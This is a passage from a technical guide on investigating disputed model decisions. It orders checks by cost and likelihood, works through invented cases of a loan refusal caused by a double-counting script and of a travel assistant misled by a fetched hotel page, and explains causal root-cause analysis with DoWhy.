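| `lime` | LIME for tables, text and images | Compatibility, because its last release is from 2020 |
| cuML | KernelSHAP on graphics cards | Tables only |
| `woodelf` | SHAP for trees with large backgrounds | Whether there are enough cases or background rows to gain time |
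| TransformerLens | Reading and replacing activations in open language models | Whether its copy gives the same answer as the served model |
| DoWhy | Finding causes upstream in a data pipeline | Whether the causal graph is right |

cuML is part of RAPIDS, a collection of software for graphics cards, and its KernelSHAP has the same default number of coalitions as `shap`. Zhang and Wang used TransformerLens for all their experiments.

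### An order of work

Two quantities should decide which check comes first: how much it costs, and how likely it is to find the cause. Suppose checks A and B cost $c_A$ and $c_B$ hours, and have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ of finding the cause. If the incident has only one cause and the team stops when it finds it, doing A first costs on average

$$c_A+(1-p_A)\,c_B$$

Doing A first takes less time on average than doing B first whenever $p_A/c_A > p_B/c_B$. For example, comparing a row with its source records might take 2 hours and find the cause 40 per cent of the time, while tracing might take 40 hours and find it 10 per cent of the time. Checking the records first would then take 26 hours on average, and tracing first would take 41.8. These figures are invented, and a team should replace them with estimates from its own past incidents.

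For most disputed decisions, this reasoning favours the following order:

1. Reproduce the decision with the saved model and input.
2. Check the data, the code and any recent changes to them.
3. Change the inputs directly and rerun the model.
4. Compute attributions, repeating them if the method uses random samples.
5. Trace the network if the team has its weights and the repair depends on an internal cause.
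6. Test the proposed cause on fresh cases.

If the fault may still be harming other people, the team should first send similar cases to a person for review. It should also go back a step if a later step leads to a better question about the data.

There is some published experience with the second step, but not with the whole order. In 2024, Meta described a system that searches recent code changes when something breaks. Simple rules, such as which team owns which code, reduce thousands of changes to a few hundred. A language model then reads up to 20 changes at a time and picks the five most likely causes, repeating until only five remain. In tests on past investigations of Meta's web code, the system had only the information available when each investigation began, and its final five included the true cause in 42 per cent of cases.

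That result is useful for a first search, but the system missed the cause in more than half of the investigations. Meta warns that such a system can mislead engineers by suggesting wrong causes, so it tries to let them reproduce the results independently. The tests covered faults in web software, and a disputed model decision may have different causes. Meta has a separate tool, Hawkeye, for debugging machine-learning workflows.

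### The refused loan

All figures in this illustration are invented. The bank reruns the saved model on the applicant's saved row and gets 0.31 again. In its first checks of the data, it finds no empty columns, no values outside their normal range, and nothing unusual about the number of recent credit applications, which is four. The change log lists an edit in May to the script that counts applications, but also a dozen other edits.

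The bank then varies her inputs. No lower debt brings her risk under the limit of 0.20 while the other columns stay the same. Fewer applications do:

| Recent applications | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.16 |

Next, the bank runs interventional TreeSHAP against a saved group of applicants who narrowly passed, whose average risk is 0.17. TreeSHAP attributes 0.09 of the 0.14 gap between her risk and that average to recent applications, 0.04 to debt, 0.02 to months at her address, zero to postcode and −0.01 to income. The calculation is exact, so the bank doesn't need to repeat it.

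The bank could have managed without SHAP for only five columns, but with 200 it could have used the ranking to decide which source records to request first. The bank asks the credit bureau for the original entries behind the applications and debt columns. The debt figure is correct, but the bureau lists only two applications. Since the edit in May, the script has counted each application twice, because it counts both when the lender opened the enquiry and when the lender closed it.

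SHAP alone could not have found that error. A letter citing "several recent credit applications" would have accurately described what drove the model's decision, even though the statement was false of the applicant.

Causal tracing doesn't apply to a tree ensemble, so the bank next tests the corrected script on other cases. It draws 60 other refusals since May in which the bureau's entries suggest double counting, and 60 in which they don't. The corrected script changes the counts only in the first group, where 14 refusals become approvals. The second group is there to check whether the correction has any other effect, which would show up as changed scores. The bank now has good reason to rerun every decision since the edit.

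### The wrong city

This example is also invented. The travel company runs an open language model on its own machines. When the company replays the saved prompt, the model gives "Portland" a probability of 0.81 and "Seattle" 0.12. The logs contain a page that the search component fetched from a Portland hotel's website, which recommends the Space Needle as a day trip. The company rebuilt its search index two days before the complaint.

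Deleting the page raises the probability of "Seattle" to 0.93. When the team changes "Portland" to "Tacoma" throughout the page, the assistant answers "Tacoma". Those two runs are strong evidence that the assistant took the city from the page. Running SHAP with the instructions, question and page as three features would add little.

Attributions would be more useful if the search component had fetched ten pages. The team could start by deleting each page in turn, which takes ten runs. If two pages mentioned Portland, deleting either one alone might change nothing. SHAP would detect this by testing combinations of pages, and ten pages have only 1,024 combinations, so the team could test them all.

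The company can repair this fault without a trace by changing how the search component ranks pages, or by leaving out hotel pages when a customer asks where a landmark is. A trace might identify the heads that copied "Portland", but switching them off could also stop the assistant from copying correct information.

Suppose instead that the assistant still answers "Portland" without the page, and that the company fine-tuned the model on its own travel guides. The easiest next step is to ask the model from before fine-tuning the same question. If that version answers "Seattle", the team should search the guides for the error. Tracing is worthwhile if that search fails, or if the company can't retrain the model and wants to change the network directly. A 12-token question in a 48-layer model requires 576 passes (12 × 48), which take about a minute at a tenth of a second each. Preparing the comparisons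 and interpreting the results would take far longer.

If the company rented the model through an API, it would have to stop after the attributions. It could still send the provider the exact prompt, the model version and the two altered pages, so the provider wouldn't have to repeat those steps.

After the repair, the team tests landmarks that it didn't use during the investigation. If the assistant makes no errors on *n* representative cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. For sixty cases, that is about 5 per cent. The team should also test questions that need a hotel page, such as one about breakfast times, in case the repair has broken those.

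### Tracing causes through the data pipeline

The bank found its faulty script by starting with one applicant. It might have found the error sooner by asking why refusals had risen in May, which is the sort of question causal root-cause analysis is designed to answer.

Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Structure-Based Root Cause Analysis of Outliers*, start from a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. They write each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term:

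$$X_j=f_j(\mathrm{PA}_j,\,N_j)$$

$\mathrm{PA}_j$ stands for the direct causes of $X_j$, and $N_j$ for everything else that affects it. The team fits these functions to data from normal operation. When an unusual value appears, the method works out the noise term at each variable and asks how much less unusual the result would be if some of those terms had been ordinary. It uses Shapley values to divide the outlier score among the variables, where

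$$S(x)=-\log P\bigl(\tau(X)\ge\tau(x)\bigr)$$

and τ measures how extreme a value is. A one-in-a-thousand event gets a higher score than a one-in-ten event.

A linear example shows how the attribution works if we divide the rise in refusals rather than the outlier score. Suppose that normally the credit bureau reports an average of 1.0 recent applications per person, the bank's script copies that number into the table, and the percentage of people refused is 10 plus 10 times the number in the table. The bank therefore normally refuses 20 per cent. One day the bureau reports 1.1, the script writes 2.1, and the bank refuses 32 per cent.

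| Step in the pipeline | Expected from its causes | Observed | Unexplained | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau's report | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1 point |
| Bank's script | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 10 points |
| Refusals | 31% | 32% | 1 point | 1 point |

The script accounts for 10 of the 12 extra points. A method that scored only the model's inputs would assign 11 points to the applications column, because it couldn't separate the bureau's data from the script's changes to it.

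DoWhy, an open-source Python library for causal inference, implements this method. It can also estimate which step in the graph changed between two periods, which would help the bank explain why refusals in June differed from those in March.

This approach is a better choice than LIME, SHAP or causal tracing when a measurement has shifted across many decisions, the team suspects a fault before the model, and it has records of normal operation. The causal directions are also easier to defend than those among an applicant's circumstances, because the bank's engineers built the pipeline and know which script writes which column, while nobody knows exactly how income affects debt.

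The method has limits in a dispute over one person. The applicant's count of four was wrong but ordinary, so an outlier score wouldn't have flagged it. If the graph leaves out a script, the method will attribute that script's effect to a later step. It can also give wrong results when two variables share a cause that the graph leaves out. For a single disputed row, the bank would do better to compare each value with its source. It could then use the graph if the same error turns up in other people's files.
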